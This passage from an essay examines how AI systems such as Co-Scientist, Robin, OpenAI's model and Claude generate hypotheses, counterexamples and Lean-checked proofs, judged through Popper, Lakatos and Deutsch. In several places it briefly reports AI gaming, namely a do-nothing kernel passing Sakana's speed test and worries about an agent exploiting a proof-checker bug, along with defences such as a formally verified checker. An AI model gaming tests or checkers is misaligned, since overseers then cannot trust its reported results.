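Some philosophers and sociologists of science doubt that a system can judge hypotheses well from the written record. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) recall a study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked their methods. The physicists ignored it because they had never heard of the author or the journal and recognised a familiar kind of crank argument. Scientists learn much of what they need for such judgements in conversation, and models can't read it unless someone writes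 it down. This is a real limitation for a reviewing agent. Unwritten expertise can help researchers decide what to test, but it doesn't replace the test, since Peltz had years of such conversations behind him and his two targets failed too.

### How much was already known

Gottweis and colleagues call the liver targets "novel". Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but in the next sentence they cite earlier experiments in which the drug suppressed the relevant liver cells in the laboratory and reduced fibrosis in rodents. Google DeepMind (2026) says that only "a handful of papers" had linked one of the successful drugs to liver fibrosis, and compares identifying it to finding a needle in a haystack.

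The idea that vorinostat might reduce fibrosis was already in the literature, so Co-Scientist retrieved and selected it rather than creating it. Such searching is useful, since no biologist can read every paper. But the new knowledge, that the drug also works in human tissue, came from the experiment.

The dispute over bacteria is harder to settle. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that sit in the chromosomes of bacteria. When a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) invades, a cf-PICI builds its own protein shell, packs itself inside and leaves to infect other cells. Cf-PICIs turn up in many species of bacteria, which was puzzling because most phages can infect only a few. The team had discovered that the shells attach to the tails of different phages. Since the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, a cf-PICI that can use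 different tails can reach many species.

Before publishing their own hypothesis, Penadés's team asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs come to exist across bacterial species. In two days it proposed that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* quotes Penadés calling this "the very same hypothesis" his team had reached through years of work.

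That comparison is misleading, because much of those years went into experiments that Co-Scientist didn't have to do. Co-Scientist also had an important clue, a 2023 paper from Penadés's group showing that cf-PICIs make their own shells but take their tails from phages. Given that paper and the right question, it was a fairly short step to suggest that the tails could come from phages with different hosts, though nobody seems to have published that idea before.

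A question with a secret answer is a good test of novelty, because the system can't have read the answer. But one success on a question chosen by people who knew the answer doesn't show how often Co-Scientist gets such questions right. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers chose many such questions in advance and reported the failures as well.

The published claims also go further than the experiments. According to a figure caption in Gottweis and colleagues' paper, laboratory experiments subsequently verified "all hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist" in the three biomedical applications. But the DNMT1 drug failed, and the experiments on tails came before Co-Scientist's hypothesis. In the third application, drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, scientists reviewed Co-Scientist's suggestions and chose which ones to test. Some of the drugs they tested killed leukaemia cells in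 culture at doses that patients could receive. This result justifies further tests, but it isn't evidence of a treatment, because many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns about this kind of mistake, in which people treat a proposal that is ready for experiment as a broader discovery.

### When the evidence goes against the guess

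A refutation is most useful when it changes the next hypothesis. POPPER shows its design agent the p-values of earlier tests, but the agent uses them only to choose another test, and the hypothesis never changes. Co-Scientist revises its hypotheses, mainly in response to its own reviews and tournament, though scientists can also give it feedback, including laboratory results. According to PsyPost, however, the liver study used a single prompt, so Co-Scientist had no chance to respond when the DNMT1 drug failed.

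An earlier experiment did complete this loop. The University of Cambridge reports that GPT-4 suggested 12 drug combinations against breast cancer cells, and three of them worked better than current drugs. After receiving the results, it suggested four more, and three of these looked promising. The higher success rate in the second round suggests that the model learned from its failures, but the numbers are small. If the six successes were spread randomly over the 16 combinations, the last four would include at least three of them about one time in eight. A fair test would also need a second copy of GPT-4 to suggest four more combinations without seeing the results.

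The most developed system of this kind is Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* describes how its agents search the literature, suggest experiments, interpret the data and update their hypotheses, while people do the laboratory work. Robin proposed ripasudil, an existing eye drug, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After drugs of this type made retinal cells clear away debris faster, Robin suggested measuring which genes had changed their activity. The results pointed to a pump that moves fats out of cells. Robin had gone on from finding a drug to investigating why it works, which AlphaEvolve left to the mathematicians who studied its hypercube.

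Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, which helped build Co-Scientist, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models can find patterns and derive consequences but cannot invent the premises of a new theory. His example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it, Newton's theory fitted almost every observation, so a program would have had very little error to correct. Zahavy expects that a program built to compress data would have explained Mercury's orbit by adding a hidden planet rather than by rethinking space and time.

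Human astronomers did that when they proposed Vulcan, so a machine that made the same guess would only have shown that it fell short of Einstein. Zahavy also defines the missing ability more broadly than the example suggests. The definition includes inferring a cause that would explain a surprising result, which Co-Scientist did when it proposed that cf-PICIs borrow tails. The argument is more plausible if it concerns only new fundamental principles, which none of the systems in this section has produced.

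Zahavy's history also shows that when a theory meets contrary evidence, the criticism that matters most can be of an earlier refutation. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, but rejected them because they mistakenly thought the equations failed to give Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein then defended a worse theory for two years. By the summer of 1915 he knew that it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, could not account for rotation and rested on a flawed proof. He went back to the idea he had dropped and had the final equations by November. An agent that drops every hypothesis that fails a test would never have found the mistake in the 1913 refutation.

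### Dead cells make no collagen

Experiments can also mislead when they measure too little. A drug that kills liver cells stops them from producing collagen, so if the researchers had measured only the glow, a poison could have looked like a treatment, much as an empty kernel passed Sakana's speed test. Guan and colleagues prevented this by staining the cell nuclei and counting the cells at the same time, but somebody had to think of measuring toxicity. Co-Scientist suggested some of the liver study's measurements, including one of how tightly DNA is packed around each gene, so an AI system can help design tests as well as propose hypotheses.

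The most quoted figure about vorinostat comes from that measurement. TGFβ had changed the packing around 636 genes, and vorinostat reduced the number of changes by 91 per cent. All five types of drug that prevented scarring reduced it to some extent, so Guan and colleagues infer that packing changes play an important role in causing fibrosis. This inference is easy to vary, because the results fit about equally well with scarring causing the packing changes. One of the five types blocks the receptor for TGFβ and removed all the changes, as we would expect if they were merely another effect of the signal. The BRD4 drug prevented scarring although it removed only 43 per cent of them. Vorinostat is a promising candidate treatment, but the experiment doesn't establish why it works.

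The hypothesis about phage tails is a better explanation. If the shell, rather than the tail, determined which bacteria a particle could enter, borrowing tails would not help a cf-PICI reach new species. If each cf-PICI could use the tails of only one phage, it would be confined to that phage's hosts. Biologists can test both points by combining shells and tails from different sources and seeing which bacteria the particles infect. The explanation also has reach, because any gene a cf-PICI carries would travel with it, so the mechanism matters for the spread of antibiotic resistance. Penadés and colleagues found this explanation first and did the experiments. But Co-Scientist produced the same explanation in words without having seen their answer, which a system that only predicts would not have done.

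## Two counterexamples of 2026: the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures

Popper wanted scientists to make bold conjectures, which rule out a great deal and seem unlikely given accepted ideas. Co-Scientist's guess about phage tails was only a short step from a paper that Penadés's group had already published. Two mathematical results from 2026 are better tests of whether a model can make bold conjectures. In each case, work with a language model disproved a famous conjecture, and most experts had believed one of the two conjectures.

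### How often the same distance can occur

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points. Longer distances in the grid do better. A grid point has 12 others at distance 5, since 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², so shrinking the whole grid to a fifth of its size gives about 6n pairs. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs is about

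n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. Because log log n grows without limit, though very slowly, the exponent sinks back toward 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that this happens with every arrangement of points. He later offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then obtained δ = 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Because δ doesn't shrink as n grows, the new arrangements eventually have more pairs than any grid by as large a factor as you like.

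The proof generalises Erdős's grid. Each grid point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers, called the Gaussian integers, factorise into primes much as whole numbers do, and the primes determine how many grid points lie at a given distance. The squared distances 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17 occur in 8, 16 and 32 directions respectively. Each further prime of the right kind doubles the count, but the exponent falls because the prime also lengthens the distance, which requires a larger grid.

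The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. It used number fields of growing degree, which extend the fractions as the Gaussian integers extend the whole numbers. Each field yields a regular grid in a space of many dimensions, where a point has f coordinates and each coordinate is a point in a plane. Some steps from one grid point to another have length 1 in all f planes at once. If we take the grid points in a bounded region and keep only their first coordinate, every such step between them becomes a unit distance in the plane.

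Suppose the resulting set has A^f points and B^f unit distances. The exponent is then

log(B^f) / log(A^f) = log B / log A

and f cancels out. As long as B stays larger than A, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, however many points there are. The difficulty is to find fields of unlimited degree that keep B larger than A. Existing theory, going back to work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s, supplies them.

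### What the checkers thought of it

Nine mathematicians who studied the proof published a shorter version with their separate comments (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, 2026). They report that the model generated the mathematics in a single attempt, and that people then improved the write-up using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI had not built the model specifically for mathematics. It ran the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. People therefore chose the question, but they gave the model no hint of the answer.

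OpenAI has released an abridged record of the model's reasoning. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, noticed that in most of it the model tries to build a counterexample rather than a proof. The model tried many ideas quickly and became methodical once it reached the one that worked. The record includes the observation that the best arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and that this could be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

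Shankar concluded that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, was more reserved. He had spent an evening mistakenly believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample instead, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation".

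Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the known construction, and to try fields of growing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Someone without the hints can still search, and if the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices, there are 2ᵏ combinations to try, about a thousand for ten choices and a billion for thirty. Gowers guesses that this proof needs a fairly short series.

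But he made that estimate with the solution in front of him, and two of his co-authors explain why the last hint is hard to think of. Sawin points out that if you fix any one field and let the distance grow, you get Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. Letting the degree grow had occurred to him, but he calls it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine of them could have found a counterexample in the time they spent studying this one. But she adds that, without the model's proof, nobody would have had a reason to bring them together to look for one.

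The guess was bold by Popper's standard. It contradicted what most experts believed, and it did so by a route that a good mathematician had considered and avoided. Popper's standard concerns what a conjecture asserts, not the courage of whoever proposes it, so the guess counts as bold even though a model doesn't lose a year of its career when an unpopular idea fails. The lack of risk may explain why the model tried the idea.

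### Three points with one destination

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) is reversible, because you can subtract the square of the second number from the first. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, you can reverse the map near that point.

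With one variable, the determinant is the slope. The function x² has zero slope at x = 0, and it cannot be reversed because it sends both 2 and −2 to 4. A polynomial whose slope is the same non-zero number everywhere is a straight line, so it can be reversed. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the same is true with more variables. The Jacobian conjecture says that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map.

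On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced that it was false. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 work on the problem during the football World Cup final, after the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested it. The counterexample turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

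y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by substituting the numbers. For the second point, for example, the last expression gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Checking the determinant takes more algebra, but a computer can do it immediately. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle within a day, and others did so in Lean.

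Such a map is hard to find, as Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them must vanish, but three polynomials of degree seven have only 3 × 120 = 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find one.

### Why the map works

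Mathew told Fortune (2026) that AI models give mathematicians the "how" without the "why". Other people supplied much of the "why" within days. In Tao's version, which draws on earlier explanations, the map amounts to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Three different pairs give the same cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of its three factors can be the linear one.

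Near any one of these pairs, however, you can undo the multiplication. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and the root still close to 1 must belong to the factor that had the root 1. This works whenever the two factors have no root in common. Such multiplication is therefore reversible near each pair but not overall, as a counterexample to the conjecture has to be.

The numbers of variables don't match yet, since a pair has five coefficients and a cubic has four. Tao fixes the scale of the factors and imposes one condition on the cubic, which leaves three dimensions on each side. The pairs now form the solution set of two equations in five unknowns, and this set has to be ordinary three-dimensional space in other coordinates. There are essentially three kinds of condition, and only one makes this true. Tao proves that this one works, but he calls it a miracle and says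 he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, gives a more geometric account, which he credits to David Speyer. From a point outside a parabola, you can draw two tangents to the curve. A map that takes a point on the parabola and a distance along the tangent there, and returns the point you reach, therefore sends two inputs to the same output. On the parabola, the two tangents merge and the map's Jacobian determinant is zero. The construction adds a variable and cancels this zero, so inputs that would have merged go to infinity instead. Alpöge's map uses a curve with three tangents through a typical point.

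This work also involved models. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations. Gao writes that the main idea was his, that Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing, and that Codex helped to check and revise them.

None of this shows how the map was found. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, set out to show that a person could have discovered it by hand (*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). His former student Stefan Maubach had pointed out that the last of the map's three expressions is x times another polynomial, so it could not belong to a reversible polynomial map. Van den Essen started from a simple expression with that property, made the simplest choice at every step, and arrived at a rescaled version of Alpöge's map. But he took his starting point from the answer, so somebody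 might have followed this route, but it may not be the one Fable took.

### Counterexamples that force better concepts

In *Proofs and Refutations*, which first appeared in the 1960s, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that a counterexample is most valuable for the concepts it forces mathematicians to invent. He was a colleague of Popper's and applied the idea of conjecture and criticism to mathematics. His main example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces,

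V − E + F = 2

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

Lakatos used the term monster-barring for saving the formula by declaring that the hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron. He preferred to look for the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube. A well-known proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible here because the inner and outer surfaces are separate. This hidden assumption then defines a concept, a solid whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed, and the formula holds for all such solids.

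The hidden assumption in the Jacobian conjecture is that points cannot escape to infinity. Mathematicians call a map proper if this holds, and Gao recalls a short argument that every proper map with a constant non-zero determinant is reversible. They knew this before 2026, so the counterexample made an old concept more important without requiring a new one. The sweep along tangents and Gao's extension of it are new, and they produce counterexamples in every dimension above two, including some that don't come from adding variables to the three-dimensional ones. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) lists counterexamples to the related Hessian and Gaussian moments conjectures. Nobody seems to have replaced the Jacobian conjecture with a better one yet, and the two-dimensional case is still open.

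The unit distance proof has produced even less in Lakatos's sense. Thomas Bloom, who writes about Erdős's problems, gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether it taught mathematicians something new. It showed that deep number theory is more relevant to plane geometry than they had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tool. Sawin tried to apply the method to two related problems, unit distances in three dimensions and the smallest number of different distances n points can have, and met serious obstacles in both.

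A few months is a short time for this, since Euler's formula took far longer to lead to modern concepts. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), also worries that AI-powered efforts now solve promising problems before the research around them has reached its full potential. If Lakatos was right, this could deprive mathematicians of concepts as well as pleasure. The Jacobian counterexample is some evidence against the worry, because it started new research. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls theorems and refutations the residue of mathematics and human understanding its real product. Popper would not have accepted that, because on his account of objective knowledge, mathematicians knew something new on 19 July, before anyone understood it.

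### Whether it was only recombination

An article on Schneier on Security (2026) divides AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The unit distance proof fits both descriptions. Alon and colleagues trace its crucial ideas to earlier work by number theorists, and Gowers says many of the ideas it needed were already in the literature.

Much human mathematics also fits the second description. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer repeats the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. His own is to replace one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. He found it in two solutions that OpenAI released in October, to problems that "could not be farther apart", and called those solutions deeply creative. Deutsch describes human conjecture in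 much the same way.

So the objection can't separate models from people as it stands, but it works better as a claim about degree. Gowers suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which nearly settled the question about different distances, would need a much longer series of hints because it joined ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. If he is right, the difference is real, but in May he saw no sign that it would last.

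The part about counterexamples has not held up. Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, published in August, that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved by then were solved by counterexamples. He also warned that the category is not clearly defined. For example, Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some point N is a sum of three primes. Formally, such an N is a counterexample to the claim that there are exceptions beyond every point, but nobody would describe the theorem that way.

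Of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classified 78, or 21 per cent, as counterexamples. This share doesn't show how often models succeed at each kind of problem, since nobody knows how many open conjectures are false. But it doesn't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. In December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The most famous of these results, on the Riemann hypothesis, is a proof.

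### The five questions for two refutations

Neither counterexample was in the written record, so neither model could have retrieved it. It is harder to tell how much of the unit distance argument was the model's own. Wood points out that the model's paper leaves out closely related earlier work. Mathematicians assume that a person who leaves out such work didn't know about it, but a model may have trained on it. Some evidence suggests that known ideas were enough. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of agents built on Google's Gemini that worked on the problem after OpenAI's announcement, without internet access, and arrived at the same central idea.

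If Alpöge's map had been wrong, arithmetic could have shown it independently of the model. Checking the unit distance proof required expert readers. They were also independent of the model, but Wood warns that it can be easier to convince people than to find a correct proof, and that a published success doesn't show how often a model has wrongly claimed success.

We know only partly how far failures guided the guesses. The Gemini system carried objections and failed attempts forward through 15 rounds and used them to choose its next direction, which is close to Popper's schema. OpenAI's model tried and dropped many ideas, but the public record of its reasoning is abridged. How Fable found the map is unclear even to specialists.

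People set a fixed standard of success by asking whether a given statement was true. But this standard doesn't favour either answer, and OpenAI's model spent most of its effort trying to refute the answer that experts expected. Neither model evaluated whether its conjecture was worth settling.

Alpöge's map shows that being hard to vary is not enough to make something an explanation. If the 4 in its first expression is changed to a 5, the determinant is no longer constant, but the map doesn't show why the 4 works. Tao's account does, except for the step he calls a miracle. The unit distance proof is an explanation by itself, because it shows why the exponent stays above 1. Some of its details were easy to vary. Sawin replaced its many primes with a single one, and the nine mathematicians replaced its tower of fields with a simpler kind. They still needed the growing degree, so varying the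 proof also showed which part is essential to the explanation.

That proof comes close to counting against Deutsch's claim about trained programs. A model produced it, it was not already in the written record, and the users only posed the question and checked the answer. The proof is weaker on reach, because its method has so far met obstacles on the most closely related problems.

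## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof that nobody had read

Mathematicians trusted the unit distance proof because experts had read it, but they trusted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had read it from start to finish. The hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. By the next day several programs had confirmed that the proof was valid, though Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it.

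### One zero in the wrong place

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied how many primes there are up to a number x. A smooth formula, the integral of 1/log t up to x, comes close to the true count. For x = 10¹² it gives about 37,607,950,281, which is 38,263 too many. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is a million in this example.

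Riemann traced the error to the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which he extended to almost all complex numbers s. Apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, each zero of this function adds a wave to the error. If the zero has real part β, the height of its wave grows like x^β. Riemann's hypothesis was that β is 1/2 for every one of these zeros.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes how the proof rules out any other value. Alpöge and Claude combined certain sums over the primes, using positive weights so that the waves from a misplaced zero cannot cancel. They showed that over long stretches of numbers the total stays below x^(1/2+ε), where ε can be as small as you like. A wave rises as well as falls, so an upper bound is enough to exclude it. For example, if a zero had real part 0.6 and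 the bound were x^0.55, then at x = 10¹⁰⁰, ignoring constants, the wave would reach 10⁶⁰ and exceed the bound of 10⁵⁵. The zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so ruling out zeros to its right also rules out zeros to its left.

The hard part is establishing the ceiling. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement in which Alpöge traces the method to Sergei Stepanov's work on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov counted the points on a curve over a finite number system by building a polynomial that vanishes m times at each point. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so the curve has at most D/m points. Mathematicians normally find repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead imitated the repeats with a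 chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested making the chain about √x links long.

That suggestion is the clearest evidence of what the model contributed. Alpöge had chosen the problem and the two ideas to combine, and he writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also had help from published work. His timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November, begins with a related argument that OpenAI had published. The case is therefore a less clean test of Deutsch's claim than the unit distance proof, for which people supplied only the question.

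In August, Anthropic reported that an earlier attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis had failed but had led to a different result, an "unintended byproduct" of the request. In Popper's schema, this is a good failure. AlphaEvolve has no way to follow a lead from a failed attempt to a different result.

### What the programs confirmed

Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, instead of a conventional paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. His announcement also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he later said that this figure was a joke and that the real one was about 60,000.

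Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. It accepts a step only if a fixed rule derives it from the axioms or from earlier steps, so a persuasive comment in the code doesn't affect the result. In 1998 Hales used long computer calculations to prove Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack balls. After several years the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was right but could not check everything. Hales then led a team that finished a formal proof in 2014.

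The Riemann proof took one day to check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers written by different programmers had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a separate check at the University of Waterloo. The five theorems in the release, which also cover a generalised form of the hypothesis, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations behind them and found no errors.

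A checker is a program too, and this year AI models became good at finding bugs in such programs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls some people worrying that an AI agent might exploit a bug in the checker instead of writing the requested proof, much as a do-nothing kernel had passed Sakana's speed test. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being told to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, and formally proved that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes standard set theory, so the checking still has to stop somewhere, as it does for Popper's jury. But a mistake would now have to get past several independent programs, which is a far stronger test than any model's review of its own work.

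### What a person still has to read

The kernel checks that the code proves the statement at the top, but it cannot check whether that statement means what mathematicians think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, although it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

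That mistake would have come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the full result, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

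Sometimes the statement itself is too long to read comfortably. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, now has an AI-written formal proof. Its statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the writer on Xena had not met anybody who had carefully checked those of the most exotic groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalising mathematics on a large scale but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A poor definition is one example of the danger, because everything built on it can still pass the kernel.

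Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the short statement of the Riemann hypothesis, along with the statements of the generalised form, by removing one clause at a time. Without the clause about trivial zeros, the statement is false, since ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. Removing the clause that excludes s = 1 makes no difference. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and the one it assigns is about −0.977. If that arbitrary value had been 0, the statement without the clause would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. This method applies Deutsch's test, changing a detail to see what fails, to a definition instead of an explanation.

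Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, though at first it was less certain that the code matched the conjecture's meaning. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, there are shortcuts that keep the work of computing the determinant manageable. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcuts, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications required to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows.

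Aaronson (2026) gives the two bounds in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's is exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both eventually outgrow every fixed power nᵏ, because nᵏ equals exp(k log n) and both 4/3 and 5/4 are greater than 1. If c were 1, Anthropic's bound would overtake n³ at log n = 27, when n is about 500 billion. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so a wide gap remains between what mathematicians can prove and what they expect.

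Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Claude wrote both the 70-page paper and its roughly 73,000 lines of Lean, and that no mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic released it. Lean's kernel could check the code, but not whether the formal statement matched Valiant's conjecture. Until a person compared the two, readers had to rely on Claude's translation, and any definition it misunderstood would probably be wrong in both the paper and the code. OpenAI's separate formal proof offers only partial protection, because a different model also had to translate the conjecture, but both models learned from much the same literature.

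### From 17 million lines to something readable

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems, which passed the same kinds of check. Meanwhile, mathematicians had begun to write accounts in ordinary mathematical prose. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that builds on the guide and on Sernau's version.

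| Version | Date | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude (Lean) | 20 November | about 17 million lines | nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 22 November | 265 pages | the main inequality |
| Sernau and colleagues (Lean), readable edition | 25 November | about 300,000 lines | nothing |
| Sernau and colleagues (Lean), compact edition | 25 November | about 76,000 lines | nothing |
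| Holtz's derivation | 2 December | a short paper | the arithmetic bound |

Both prose accounts explain how the Riemann hypothesis follows from an upper bound on sums over primes, but neither proves the bound. Rubinstein reduces it to 13 hypotheses in classical terms, none of which the guide proves outright. So two weeks after the release, a mathematician could read why such a bound would imply the Riemann hypothesis, but most of the reasons the bound holds were only in the code.

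That makes it too early to say how much of the mathematics is new. Williams recalls that in March Terence Tao expected a proof to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Tao later speculated that a proof might come around 2050 with AI's help. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. Zador, who is not a mathematician, had Claude sort the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had the widest range of the five, with steps spread over the equivalent of 12 fields and 29 per cent of the links between steps joining two different fields.

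These figures fit Tao's second possibility, but they are weak evidence for it. A program assigned the steps by the names of files and results. It used Alpöge's original version, most of which he suspected was unnecessary, so some of the breadth could come from steps the proof doesn't need. A map of Sernau's version would be more informative.

Zador's other comparison, to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of moves, undersells the approach. If each of the 76,000 lines in the compact edition offered just two choices, there would be 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible proofs, a number with nearly 23,000 digits. No machine can search that many without a very good way of choosing where to look, and trying every option is unlikely to produce a chain √x links long. For now, the proof is probably best described as a new combination of known tools with at least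 one surprising idea. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP may contain more that is new. Zhang Jiaxin, in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) ("Two AI companies publish proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day"), reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thinks they go far beyond earlier techniques, though their range of use needs more study.

### The complaint about Navier–Stokes

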